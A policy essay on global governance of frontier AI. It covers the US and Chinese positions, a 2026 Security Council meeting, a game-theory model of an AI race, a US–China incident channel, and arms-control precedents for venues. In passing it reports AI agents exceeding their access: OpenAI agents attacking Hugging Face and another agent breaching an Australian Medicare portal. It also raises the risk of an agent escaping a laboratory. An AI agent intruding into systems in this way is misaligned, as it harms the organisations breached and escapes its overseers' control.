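Even the full $3 billion would not change who builds frontier AI. Divided evenly among the Group's 134 countries, it comes to about $22 million each, enough at 2025 prices for roughly 700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with nothing left for electricity or staff. That amount could make a real difference to a university or a regulator, which is closer to the fund's purpose. At the 8 July meeting, participants called financing the largest and least-discussed part of the AI divide.

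### Does wider participation take too long?

Some decisions about AI have to be made before 193 governments can agree on them. UN members spent 11 months settling the Dialogue's mandate. At the rates the Scientific Panel reported, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete would have doubled between one and a half and nearly three times in that period. When agents are breaking into a company's servers, the people who can stop them need to talk within hours.

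*Governing AI for Humanity* argues that rules must cover the whole world to work, because companies can otherwise move to wherever standards are lowest, and because incidents will cross borders. A government that had no part in writing a rule also has less reason to enforce it.

This reply is stronger for some rules than for others. A limit on the largest training runs would currently need the consent of the United States, China and a few chip suppliers, and waiting for other countries to agree would gain little. Excluded countries also sometimes follow rules they did not write. For example, a committee from 28 jurisdictions sets the international standards for bank capital, and dozens of other countries have adopted at least part of them, mainly to reassure investors.

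Wider consent matters more when a rule depends on what happens in many countries. Smugglers can route chips through any port with a cooperative customs office. A developer that wants to avoid inspection can look for a host country with cheap power and no AI law. As training gets cheaper, more countries will be able to produce models that only two can produce now. Governments could reasonably let a small group handle emergencies and draft the first technical limits, if other countries can join the talks before the limits apply to them.

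The Montreal Protocol on ozone shows what it can take to bring developing countries into a treaty. India and China stayed out at first because they did not want to bear the cost of replacing chemicals that richer countries had used for decades. In 1990 the protocol's members agreed to set up a fund to cover developing countries' costs, and India and China had both joined by 1992. The ozone fund paid governments to meet a specific duty, but no one has yet said what a country receiving money from the proposed AI fund would have to do about safety in return.

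## Why the United States and China hold back

Rich countries accepted limits on ozone-destroying chemicals before poorer ones did. With frontier AI, the United States and China would have to accept limits first, but neither government has offered to put its companies under international control. American officials openly oppose such control. Chinese officials praise the UN's work on AI but say little about letting foreigners inspect Chinese laboratories.

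### The American position

Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has explained the American position to the Security Council two years in a row. In September 2025, he "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI", according to Briefly's *U.S. breaks with UN on global AI oversight*. A month earlier, the United States had let the General Assembly create the Global Dialogue and the UN Scientific Panel without a vote.

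Trump made the same case to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026. According to Arab News, he said that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and that he would not stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. The next day, Kratsios told the Security Council that Americans' elected representatives would regulate AI for Americans and that other countries should do the same for their own people (Anews, *'US totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

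US federal regulation of AI has been light so far. Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the scheme is voluntary and that the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing.

The administration has also been leaving international bodies. The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026, and that month Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 other organisations, about half of them part of the UN. The country will leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026. It has stayed in the ITU, which has an American secretary-general.

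The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, to the Global Dialogue in Geneva, but sent Kratsios himself to the Security Council. That must be partly because Trump and his team were in New York that week anyway, but the United States also has a veto in the Council and had none in Geneva.

The Trump administration does cooperate on some things. In his 2025 speech to the General Assembly, Trump proposed using AI to help verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, and hoped that the UN could play a constructive role. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, Trump said in November 2026 that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value. American officials consistently object to an international body that could tell American companies what to do.

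### The Chinese position

China has backed the UN since the Council first discussed AI in 2023. That year, its ambassador supported a central coordinating role for the UN in setting principles, according to the South China Morning Post's *China says AI should not become a ‘runaway horse’*. When the Global Dialogue was launched two years later, Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called the resolution behind it a "significant step forward" (Ma, 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*).

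China risks little by supporting the Dialogue, since the Dialogue cannot bind anyone and many of the developing countries that take part share China's complaints about access to technology. Supporting it also lets China present itself as more cooperative than the United States.

China's main complaint is about American export controls, which have restricted its access to advanced chips since 2022. In December 2024 its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that China "firmly opposes discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences", China Daily (2024) reported. In 2025 China itself restricted exports of rare-earth minerals that manufacturers elsewhere need, so it objects less to export controls in general than to being subject to them.

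It is less clear whether China would accept foreign inspectors, because its officials seem not to have addressed the question at the UN. China does regulate AI at home. It requires companies to label AI-generated content, for example, and in September 2026 it published the third version of its AI safety framework. But regulating its own companies does not mean that it would let Americans inspect Chinese laboratories. In 2020 Beijing declined to join nuclear arms talks with the United States and Russia, saying that its arsenal was much smaller than theirs. A country that is behind has reason to worry that inspectors will discover its weaknesses, or that a limit will make the gap permanent.

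The United States has also refused inspections in the past. In 2001 it rejected a protocol that would have added them to the Biological Weapons Convention, partly to protect American companies' secrets.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

France held the Security Council's presidency in September 2026 and used it to call a meeting on AI and international security. The Council had discussed AI before, but this was its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibility for peace because it makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. A European diplomat quoted in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN* worried that algorithms interacting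 with each other could one day trigger a war.

Four outside speakers briefed Security Council members. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) has the fullest account of their requests. Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026) adds Bengio's call for licensing. Xinhua's Chinese-language report covers France and Russia, and the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office published Britain's speech as *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

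| Speaker | What they asked for |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, UN Scientific Panel | Licences for frontier AI; a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one; agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks; fast incident reporting; secure channels for sharing vulnerabilities |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; ways to verify commitments; common safety tests; notice of incidents that affect global security |
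| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Disclosure of incidents, perhaps with compulsory sharing of agents' full activity records; more open-source AI |
| Jean-Noël Barrot, France | Rules that states write together within the UN; stronger safeguards; a global governance mechanism |
| Ed Miliband, Britain | Rigorous testing; government access to information about what companies are doing; stronger defences; a single set of global principles and standards |
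| Michael Kratsios, United States | National regulation and shared good practice, with no new global structures |
| Fu Cong, China | Better regulation and emergency response; cooperation across borders; open-source AI; no rival technology blocs |
| Russia's deputy ambassador | Controls set by each state; talks between governments, by consensus |

All four outside speakers wanted companies or governments to share information about incidents. Sharing it would have helped Australia but would leave companies free to build what they like. Only Bengio asked for licences, which a regulator could refuse. Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. Amodei promised that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. In both cases the company would still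 decide whether the evidence was good enough.

Bengio's request may have been awkward for the UN Scientific Panel, which is not supposed to prescribe policy. He is free to want a licensing system, but American diplomats could fairly ask in what capacity he was speaking.

Fu Cong accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to keep their technological edge, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He also said that technology giants should accept regulation by law and public oversight. Delangue gave him some unexpected support. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that Delangue's company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. Having fewer restrictions also makes a model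 more useful to attackers.

No Chinese developer spoke at the meeting, although Zhang (2026) had reported that day, in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, that two were expected to brief the Council. Ministers therefore heard American companies say what they would accept, but had only Fu's word for what Chinese companies would do.

Britain tried to stay close to both the companies and Washington. Miliband said that the companies' warnings were right and that governments could not leave the problem to them. But he proposed pursuing global standards through Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and stressed how closely the British AI Security Institute works with the United States. He will need American consent there too, because the G20 works by consensus.

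### What the veto allows

The Security Council is the only UN body that can impose binding decisions on every member state. A substantive decision needs nine of the 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can block it by voting against it, but not by abstaining. The veto doesn't apply to procedural questions, so the United States could not have used it to keep AI off the agenda.

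An order to stop a training run in California would therefore need American consent, and an order to stop one in Hangzhou would need China's. The UN Charter requires a state to abstain from voting on recommendations for settling a dispute in which it is involved, but not on sanctions or other compulsory measures, which are what a state that refused to restrain a dangerous laboratory would have to fear.

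The Stimson Center, an American think tank, noted after the 2025 debate that the Council's permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945. Adding members would not stop the United States or China from blocking resolutions unless they gave up their vetoes, which neither is likely to do.

The Council can still act when its five permanent members agree. In 2004 it unanimously adopted resolution 1540, which requires every state to have laws against terrorists and other private groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution could require states to make developers test their models for dangerous biological knowledge. That would partly meet Amodei's first request without limiting any permanent member's armed forces. It would not address an agent that escapes from a laboratory, and it would bind many countries that had no vote on it.

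### A two-player example

A simple example from game theory helps explain why two governments would keep racing even if both would prefer a safer pace. Suppose each government either restrains its developers or lets them race, without knowing what the other will do. Nobody has measured the payoffs, so the ones used here are illustrative.

| A government's choice | If the other side restrains | If the other side races |
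|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the other side shows restraint. The expected payoff is then 4*p* for restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* for racing. Restraint is better only if 4*p* > 2 + *p*, so *p* must exceed 2/3.

A government that thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to hold back should therefore race, even though both would be better off if both held back. Its rival reasons the same way and also races, so each gets 2 instead of 4. This can happen even if neither government is reckless or wants the other's defeat.

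Even imperfect verification makes restraint less risky if it gives early warning. If a government can spot a rival's secret training run in time to respond, restraining alone might be worth 1 instead of 0. The expected value of restraint is then 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, which beats racing when *p* exceeds 1/2. The same 60 per cent chance is now enough.

If the payoff from racing alone is 5 instead, racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* at any probability. Even a government certain of its rival's restraint would race, because 5 is more than 4. Trust alone cannot prevent this, and neither can early warning that only raises the payoff from restraining alone to 1. Racing alone has to become less attractive. For example, if a government that broke the agreement lost 2 through sanctions, its payoff would fall back to 3 and the threshold would return to 2/3.

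#### The assumptions that matter

Trump's position fits the last version best. Frudd quotes him as saying of superintelligence, "Whoever wins SI wins." Racing alone should have a very high payoff if the winner gains a decisive and lasting advantage, but a much lower one if the winner might lose control of what it has built or the loser could copy the technology within a year.

The danger when both countries race also matters. Bengio told the Council that "the race threatens every nation". In the original example, lowering the payoff from mutual racing from 2 to 1 reduces the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2, as early warning does. So someone who agrees with Trump about the prize and someone who agrees with Bengio about the danger can both reason correctly and reach opposite conclusions.

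The example also treats each country as a single player and gives both the same payoffs. But American companies are racing each other as well as China, and the country in the lead may value racing differently from the one behind. Bengio rejects the idea that the companies have no alternative, and called the race "the product of choices" that they make themselves. A government can change those choices at home, although each company would still worry about foreign competitors.

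Finally, each government in the example chooses only once, while real governments choose repeatedly. Each can therefore punish the other's cheating later, which makes restraint easier to sustain. The threat of punishment works less well if a short period of racing could decide the outcome permanently.

### The American case and the replies

Critics of the American position often treat it as simple unwillingness to be told what to do. There is more to it than that.

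One argument is that rivals would capture a global body. Most UN members build no frontier AI and would lose little by restricting it, so they could outvote a country that would lose a great deal. Authoritarian governments are also good at getting their own aims into neutral-sounding texts. Russia started the process that led to the UN convention on cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in 2024 despite warnings from human rights groups and technology companies that governments could use it for surveillance. Even a well-written AI treaty might constrain the United States more than China in practice, because American courts, journalists and whistleblowers would probably expose a company that cheated, while a Chinese company's cheating might stay secret.

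The United States could resist capture better by taking part. A treaty on frontier AI would achieve little without it, so American negotiators could refuse a bad text. Even as an observer, the United States reportedly helped soften the Council of Europe convention. The worry about secret cheating is more serious, and it is a good reason to refuse a treaty that nobody can verify. It is not a good reason to oppose the UN Scientific Panel, which cannot give orders to anyone.

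The second argument is that global rules for AI would be hard to get right and hard to correct. Kratsios told the Council that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand", and AI models change faster than diplomats can revise a treaty. If one country writes a bad law, others can see the results and choose differently, but a bad global rule applies everywhere, and changing it may require the agreement of governments that have come to like it.

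This is a strong argument against putting detailed technical limits in a treaty, but a weaker one against simpler duties. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, governments agreed a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents by September, and it entered into force in October. But the disaster had given them a reason to hurry, and they had an existing agency to work through. National regulation can also be slow or poorly informed, since governments depend on companies to tell them about incidents.

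Trump seems most persuaded by the argument that rules would make the United States lose its lead. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says that having American laboratories at the frontier is the best defence against dangerous foreign models. The strongest version of the argument is that somebody will build very powerful AI regardless, and that it is safer for a democracy with independent courts to build it first than to give a less accountable government time to catch up.

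However, a lead does little to protect a country from its own AI systems. OpenAI's agents carried out the July attack on Hugging Face, and another OpenAI agent got into the Australian portal. Both incidents contradict Bessent's claim, reported by Frudd, that any AI-based attack comes from foreign models, which he called "predominantly Chinese". A country could also keep its lead if both countries slowed down together under rules that each could check.

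That last reply creates another problem, because China has reason to reject a limit that preserves the American lead. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reported. The two governments will find it easiest to agree on measures that don't change their relative positions, the obvious one being to warn each other about accidents.

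### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

Xi visited the White House on 24 September, the day after the Security Council meeting. According to Hürriyet Daily News (2026), he said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The two governments then agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other.

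The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" between the United States and China, while the Chinese version calls it an "AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The difference in name hardly matters, but the texts also don't say what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other.

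The experts VOA interviewed suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one in Australia would meet Triolo's threshold if it happened in China, but probably not Chan's, since nobody has reported serious harm.

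Triolo also said that each government would first need a domestic system requiring big AI companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise an American official could not warn the Chinese government about an incident that OpenAI had not yet reported to the US government. The channel would also need technical staff and a way to protect sensitive information, because a detailed account of how an AI agent broke into a server could teach the other side to do the same.

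#### From September to late November

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

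Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, after a summit of Pacific economies. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI and not to let AI take major military action on its own. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports his view that the agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy.

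This could be an important promise, but so far the main evidence for it is an American official's account. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put it in a written statement after the talks. "Major" military action has no agreed definition, and a commander under pressure could approve a machine's recommendation in seconds without really considering it. In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden, Trump's predecessor, agreed more narrowly that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that commitment.

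By late November, neither government seemed to have said publicly what would trigger the incident channel or whether anyone had used it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in December.

After two months, it is too soon to call the channel a failure, but the two countries have had trouble keeping such contacts going. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and never announced a second round. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An incident channel is most useful in that kind of crisis, when politicians may not want to look cooperative.

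### Do bilateral talks replace wider forums?

Some governments might hope that Washington and Beijing will deal with frontier AI between them, leaving the UN to discuss access and training. A bilateral deal would cover most of the computing power and would not require 193 countries to agree on a text. McGuire thought the September summit's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear, which suggests that governments waiting for such a deal could wait a long time.

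A channel between only the United States and China also leaves other countries uninformed. It would not have helped with the Medicare breach, which involved an American company and an Australian server. Washington and Beijing might also prefer to keep an embarrassing incident between themselves. Each could avoid stricter commitments elsewhere by claiming that the talks were already addressing the issue.

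But bilateral agreements have sometimes made wider ones possible. In August 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty to a conference in Geneva. Other countries then won changes, including a promise by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament, and the treaty opened for signature the following year. In 2014, the United States and China jointly announced their climate targets, which helped other governments reach the Paris Agreement a year later. Trump has since withdrawn the United States from that agreement twice, so starting jointly doesn't guarantee that both countries will stay in.

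In both cases the two powers brought their common position to a forum where other governments were already negotiating. The Center on International Cooperation similarly suggests that, on AI, coalitions of like-minded states and the US–China deal might eventually converge in UN processes open to all states. For now the US administration has ruled out anything it regards as global governance, which makes a treaty unlikely but leaves room for more limited steps.

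Incident reporting is the best area for the United States and China to try an agreement that other countries could later join. The two governments would define a serious incident and agree on what a warning must contain. Only after they published the definition could other countries adopt it and add their own contact points. The United States would not have to accept a new regulator, and China could hardly object to sharing safety information with the developing countries it says it speaks up for.

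## Choosing a venue, and what to do when one is blocked

Supporters of an incident-reporting agreement also need to decide where to propose it. About a dozen forums now deal with AI, each with its own members and rules, so the same proposal could pass in one and fail in another. Researchers have disagreed for years about whether this variety is useful or whether governments should bring AI under a central body.

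### One body or many

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws on the history of trade, environmental and arms agreements to address this question. One argument for a central body is cost, since every extra forum needs its own staff and experts, and small states and charities cannot afford to attend them all. In 2027 a ministry with two AI specialists will have to cover the Global Dialogue in New York in May and the AI summit in Geneva in June, as well as any meetings that WAICO and the G20 arrange.

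Separate forums can also work against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-damaging chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. This added to the emissions that climate negotiators were trying to cut, and the protocol's members took almost thirty years to agree on a fix.

Having many forums also makes it easier for a government to take an issue to whichever one suits it best, a practice known as forum shopping. Richer countries did not want the UN's trade and development body to deal with intellectual property, so they pushed the subject to another UN agency and then to the World Trade Organization, over developing countries' protests. A government that does not want to report AI incidents could say that the Global Dialogue is already discussing safety, knowing that the Dialogue cannot require anything of it.

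But forum shopping can also rescue a blocked proposal. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI. The United States blocked it at the G7 the following year, and the talks moved to the OECD. They led to the Global Partnership on AI, which the United States joined in 2020.

The main argument against a central body is that governments would take too long to build it. Cihon and colleagues compare two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a cut of 38 per cent. The later round also covered services and patents, so the number of countries does not explain all of the difference. Two features of AI also tend to slow such talks. A few states have far more at stake than the rest, and companies know more than governments do.

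A central body could also go wrong after it opened. A company that wanted to influence the rules would have to lobby only one body, although a large company can afford to send people to every small forum. Governments might also be stuck with a badly designed body, because opponents of a better one could point out that one already existed. Cihon and colleagues thought this could be worse than fragmentation, which they expected to last. They advised governments to monitor whether the various bodies were filling gaps or contradicting each other.

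By November 2025 there were 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide, according to Camelli and de Mooij. They worry that incompatible national rules raise companies' costs and leave loopholes, so they propose a Global AI Governance Roadmap, a single framework with six annexes on subjects such as testing frontier models and making national rules compatible. In their view, work on climate change, migration and pandemic preparedness advanced only when governments brought scattered efforts into one agreement.

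The climate example is less encouraging than the Roadmap suggests. As Cihon and colleagues point out, negotiators watered down the Paris Agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, and the United States left anyway. Another problem is that governments would have to negotiate the Roadmap's annexes, and the Global Dialogue is not a negotiating forum. Still, the annexes are the best part of the plan, since governments could finish one without waiting for the other five. Cihon and colleagues saw promise in a similar approach, in which powerful states could join separate agreements one at a time.

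Neither the United States nor China has offered to give a single body authority over AI, so for now advocates have to work with existing venues.

### Four tests for a venue

An advocate can compare venues by asking whether the states that matter are members, whether the venue can make decisions, whether it can check that members keep their commitments, and how soon it could act.

Which states matter depends on the aim. A limit on large training runs needs to include the states where companies train frontier models, while a rule against sexual deepfakes of children needs to include every state where people make or share them. Few venues do well on all four tests, partly because powerful states prefer venues where the other members cannot overrule them.

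A duty to notify other governments of serious AI incidents needs to include the United States and China, because their companies develop most frontier models. It also needs to include nearly every other country, because an AI agent might break into computers there.

| Venue | Are the states that matter inside? | Can it decide? | Can it check? | How soon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogue | Yes, it is open to all UN members | No, though governments may agree "common understandings" | No | May 2027 |
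| G7 and OECD | The United States is, China is not | Yes, but texts on AI are non-binding | The OECD publishes companies' reports without verifying them | 2027, with the United States presiding over the G7 |
| G20 | Both powers and most large economies are | Yes, by consensus, but texts are non-binding | No | 2027, under Britain's presidency |
| Security Council | Both powers are, with vetoes; most states have no vote | Yes, and it can bind every state | It could appoint a committee or experts | Within days if no permanent member objects |
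| WAICO | China is, the United States is not | Unclear until its voting rules are public | No such function announced | Unclear, as it is not yet operating |
| US–China channel | Only the two powers are | Yes, if both agree | No arrangement announced | Agreed in principle, terms still open |

None of the six could check compliance today, which is harder for AI than it was for nuclear accidents. In 1986, instruments at a Swedish power station picked up fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet government announced the disaster. An AI agent in a server may leave traces that only its developer recognises, and Australia might never have found the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email. A notification duty would therefore depend on national laws that require companies to report incidents and let officials see the records.

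The Security Council has the most formal power, but the United States could veto a resolution. WAICO and the G7 each include only one of China and the United States, so companies in the other country would have little reason to follow what the members agreed.

The best place to start is the US–China channel. The two governments have already agreed to warn each other about serious incidents, so the limited aim would be to get them to define the term. The next step would be the G20, where Britain can put the definition on the agenda in 2027 and Australia, India, Brazil and South Africa would normally have seats. Other countries could use the Global Dialogue in May to say what they would need to be told, and how quickly.

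An advocate in Canberra or Nairobi has little influence over private talks between Washington and Beijing, so it makes sense to prepare the G20 proposal at the same time. The OECD published a common format for reporting AI incidents in 2025, which Britain could use as a draft if the talks produced nothing. A G20 text would not create a legal duty, which would take a treaty or a Security Council resolution. Either would be easier to agree on once governments had used the definition for a year or two.

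### Landmines and the Ottawa process

The G20 works by consensus, so either power could stop the proposal there as well. Supporters of arms control have faced this problem for decades. They have sometimes kept negotiating, sometimes moved the issue to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a text, and sometimes left to write a treaty with willing states.

The best-known case of leaving a blocked venue is the ban on anti-personnel landmines. In the mid-1990s, governments tried to restrict these mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. A review conference ended in May 1996 with tighter rules but no ban, and governments could delay complying with some of the new rules for up to nine years.

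In October 1996, Canada held a meeting in Ottawa for governments that supported a ban on anti-personnel mines. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the delegates by inviting them to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated. They finished the text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that let a two-thirds majority settle disputes. The United States wanted an exception for mines in Korea, among other changes, and withdrew when the others refused. In December, 122 states signed the treaty.

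About 160 states belong to the Mine Ban Treaty, but the United States, Russia, China and India have never joined. Much of the treaty's success comes from its members, which have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. Many of these states used to make or lay mines.

The effect on countries outside the treaty is harder to measure. Open trade in anti-personnel mines has almost stopped, even from countries that did not sign, but the United States had already suspended its exports in 1992. American policy on using mines has changed from one president to the next. Russia has laid large numbers in Ukraine since 2022, and the United States agreed to send some to Ukraine in 2024. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the treaty because they feared Russia.

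### The nuclear weapons ban

Supporters of a nuclear weapons ban used a similar method for a harder goal. Member states of the main nuclear treaty, the NPT, review its progress by consensus, so the ban's supporters persuaded the General Assembly to call a separate conference that could decide by majority. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It entered into force in 2021, and its first review conference was due in November 2026, according to UA.News' *UN Committee Backs Japan’s Nuclear Disarmament Resolution* (2026).

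None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the ban, so it binds only states without nuclear weapons. Supporters hope it will make nuclear weapons shameful and persuade banks to stop financing the companies that make them. Some investors have stopped, but the nuclear-armed states have continued to modernise their arsenals.

Staying in the older forum has not worked well either. Jiji Press's *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) notes that the NPT's review conference failed to reach a consensus in May 2026. The two conferences before it also failed. Supporters of the ban therefore gave up less by leaving that forum than the ban's small effect on arsenals might suggest.

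### Autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, under the CCW for more than a decade. In 2023 the members told a group of government experts to work out the "elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether it would be binding. The Netherlands, as chair, turned these elements into a draft known as the rolling text. In September 2025, 42 countries said it was a good enough basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

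Meanwhile, supporters took the issue to the General Assembly. Its first resolution, in 2023, asked the Secretary-General to collect views from states and others. The second arranged talks in New York that included all states for the first time, as Stop Killer Robots explained in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). Those talks included dozens of countries outside the CCW, which has only 128 members. In 2025 the Assembly asked the experts to finish the elements with a view to negotiations.

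Drafts go to the First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and then to the full Assembly. The table lists votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | Due in December |

Small changes in vote totals are weak evidence of a change in support, because some states miss one vote and attend the next. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the 2024 rise from 161 to 166 yes votes to five countries that had not voted yes in committee.

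In UN votes on lethal autonomous weapons, which countries are opposed matters more than the size of the majority. In 2023 the opponents in committee were Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. The United Nations recorded only Belarus, North Korea and Russia against the 2024 resolution. In October 2026 Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against and China abstained, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The United States, which has the strongest armed forces, had voted in favour in 2023 and 2024 but against in 2025, though supporters kept their large majority in the Assembly.

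#### The November 2026 review conference

In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called this a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The CCW's members met in Geneva in November for a review conference that could authorise negotiations. Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of the year.

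Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Red Cross and campaigners wanted the work finished within a year. The United States had suggested five years of work on a non-binding text. China says it will support a binding instrument when conditions are ripe, which a French researcher described to Excélsior as calculated ambiguity.

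By midweek, campaigners counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). With 128 members, the convention might well have approved negotiations by majority vote, but it works by consensus, and the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. Russia also objected to the rules of procedure, forcing some formal meetings to be cancelled, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026).

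Delegates reached a compromise after 4 a.m. on 21 November. The experts have two years to "elaborate" an instrument. The conference president explained that this verb was chosen because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

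Stop Killer Robots fairly called the mandate "watered-down". The mandate is still better for supporters than the American proposal because it is three years shorter and leaves a binding treaty possible, though any member can refuse such a treaty in 2028.

Some observers and former military officials told the Cyprus Mail that states should be ready to consider a process outside the convention. Supporters could also let the experts finish and then take the text to the General Assembly. Australia took a treaty banning all nuclear tests to the Assembly in 1996, after India blocked it in a Geneva forum that works by consensus. The Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

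The test ban has not entered into force because the United States and China, among others, have not ratified it. Even so, only India, Pakistan and North Korea openly tested nuclear weapons in the 25 years after the Assembly voted. The treaty is only part of the reason, since the larger powers had stopped testing before the vote, but it probably made resuming tests more embarrassing.

### When leaving a blocked forum works

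A breakaway treaty binds only the states that join it, so it works if those states have something important to give up or if it changes the conduct of states that stay outside. The landmine treaty would have done a lot of good even if no outsider had changed its conduct, because its members had mines to destroy. The nuclear ban depends almost entirely on outsiders, and they have hardly changed their conduct.

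Autonomous weapons are somewhere in between. They are fairly cheap to make and could spread quickly, and many of the countries that might buy them voted for the Assembly's resolution. A treaty could therefore shrink the market even if the United States, Russia and Israel did not join. It would be hardest to sustain in wartime, when governments might leave for the reasons Finland left the landmine treaty.

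Frontier AI is more like nuclear weapons than landmines in this respect. Few of the governments that might start a breakaway process have frontier developers to restrain, and companies in the United States and China could carry on without them. The public would probably feel less disgust, too. Photographs of children who had lost their legs made landmines hard for any minister to defend, whereas hundreds of millions of people use AI models and find them helpful.

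However, AI companies need foreign customers far more than the makers of mines or nuclear weapons do, which gives other governments some power over them. Without the United States signing on, a group of states could require any company that sells AI services in their markets to tell them when one of its systems, released or not, breaks into a computer on their territory. Such a rule would have required OpenAI to warn Australia about the Medicare breach, which involved an unreleased model. The rule would be hard to enforce because members would have to be willing to shut out a company that broke it, and that gets harder as their hospitals and banks come to rely on its models. The United States might also retaliate with tariffs.

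Controlling access to its markets would not let the same group limit what companies train at home. To do that, it would need some control over chips. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, while Taiwan, South Korea and Japan supply much of the rest of the production chain. If these four acted together, neither great power could easily ignore their conditions, but all four depend on the United States for security.

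## Building a coalition of states

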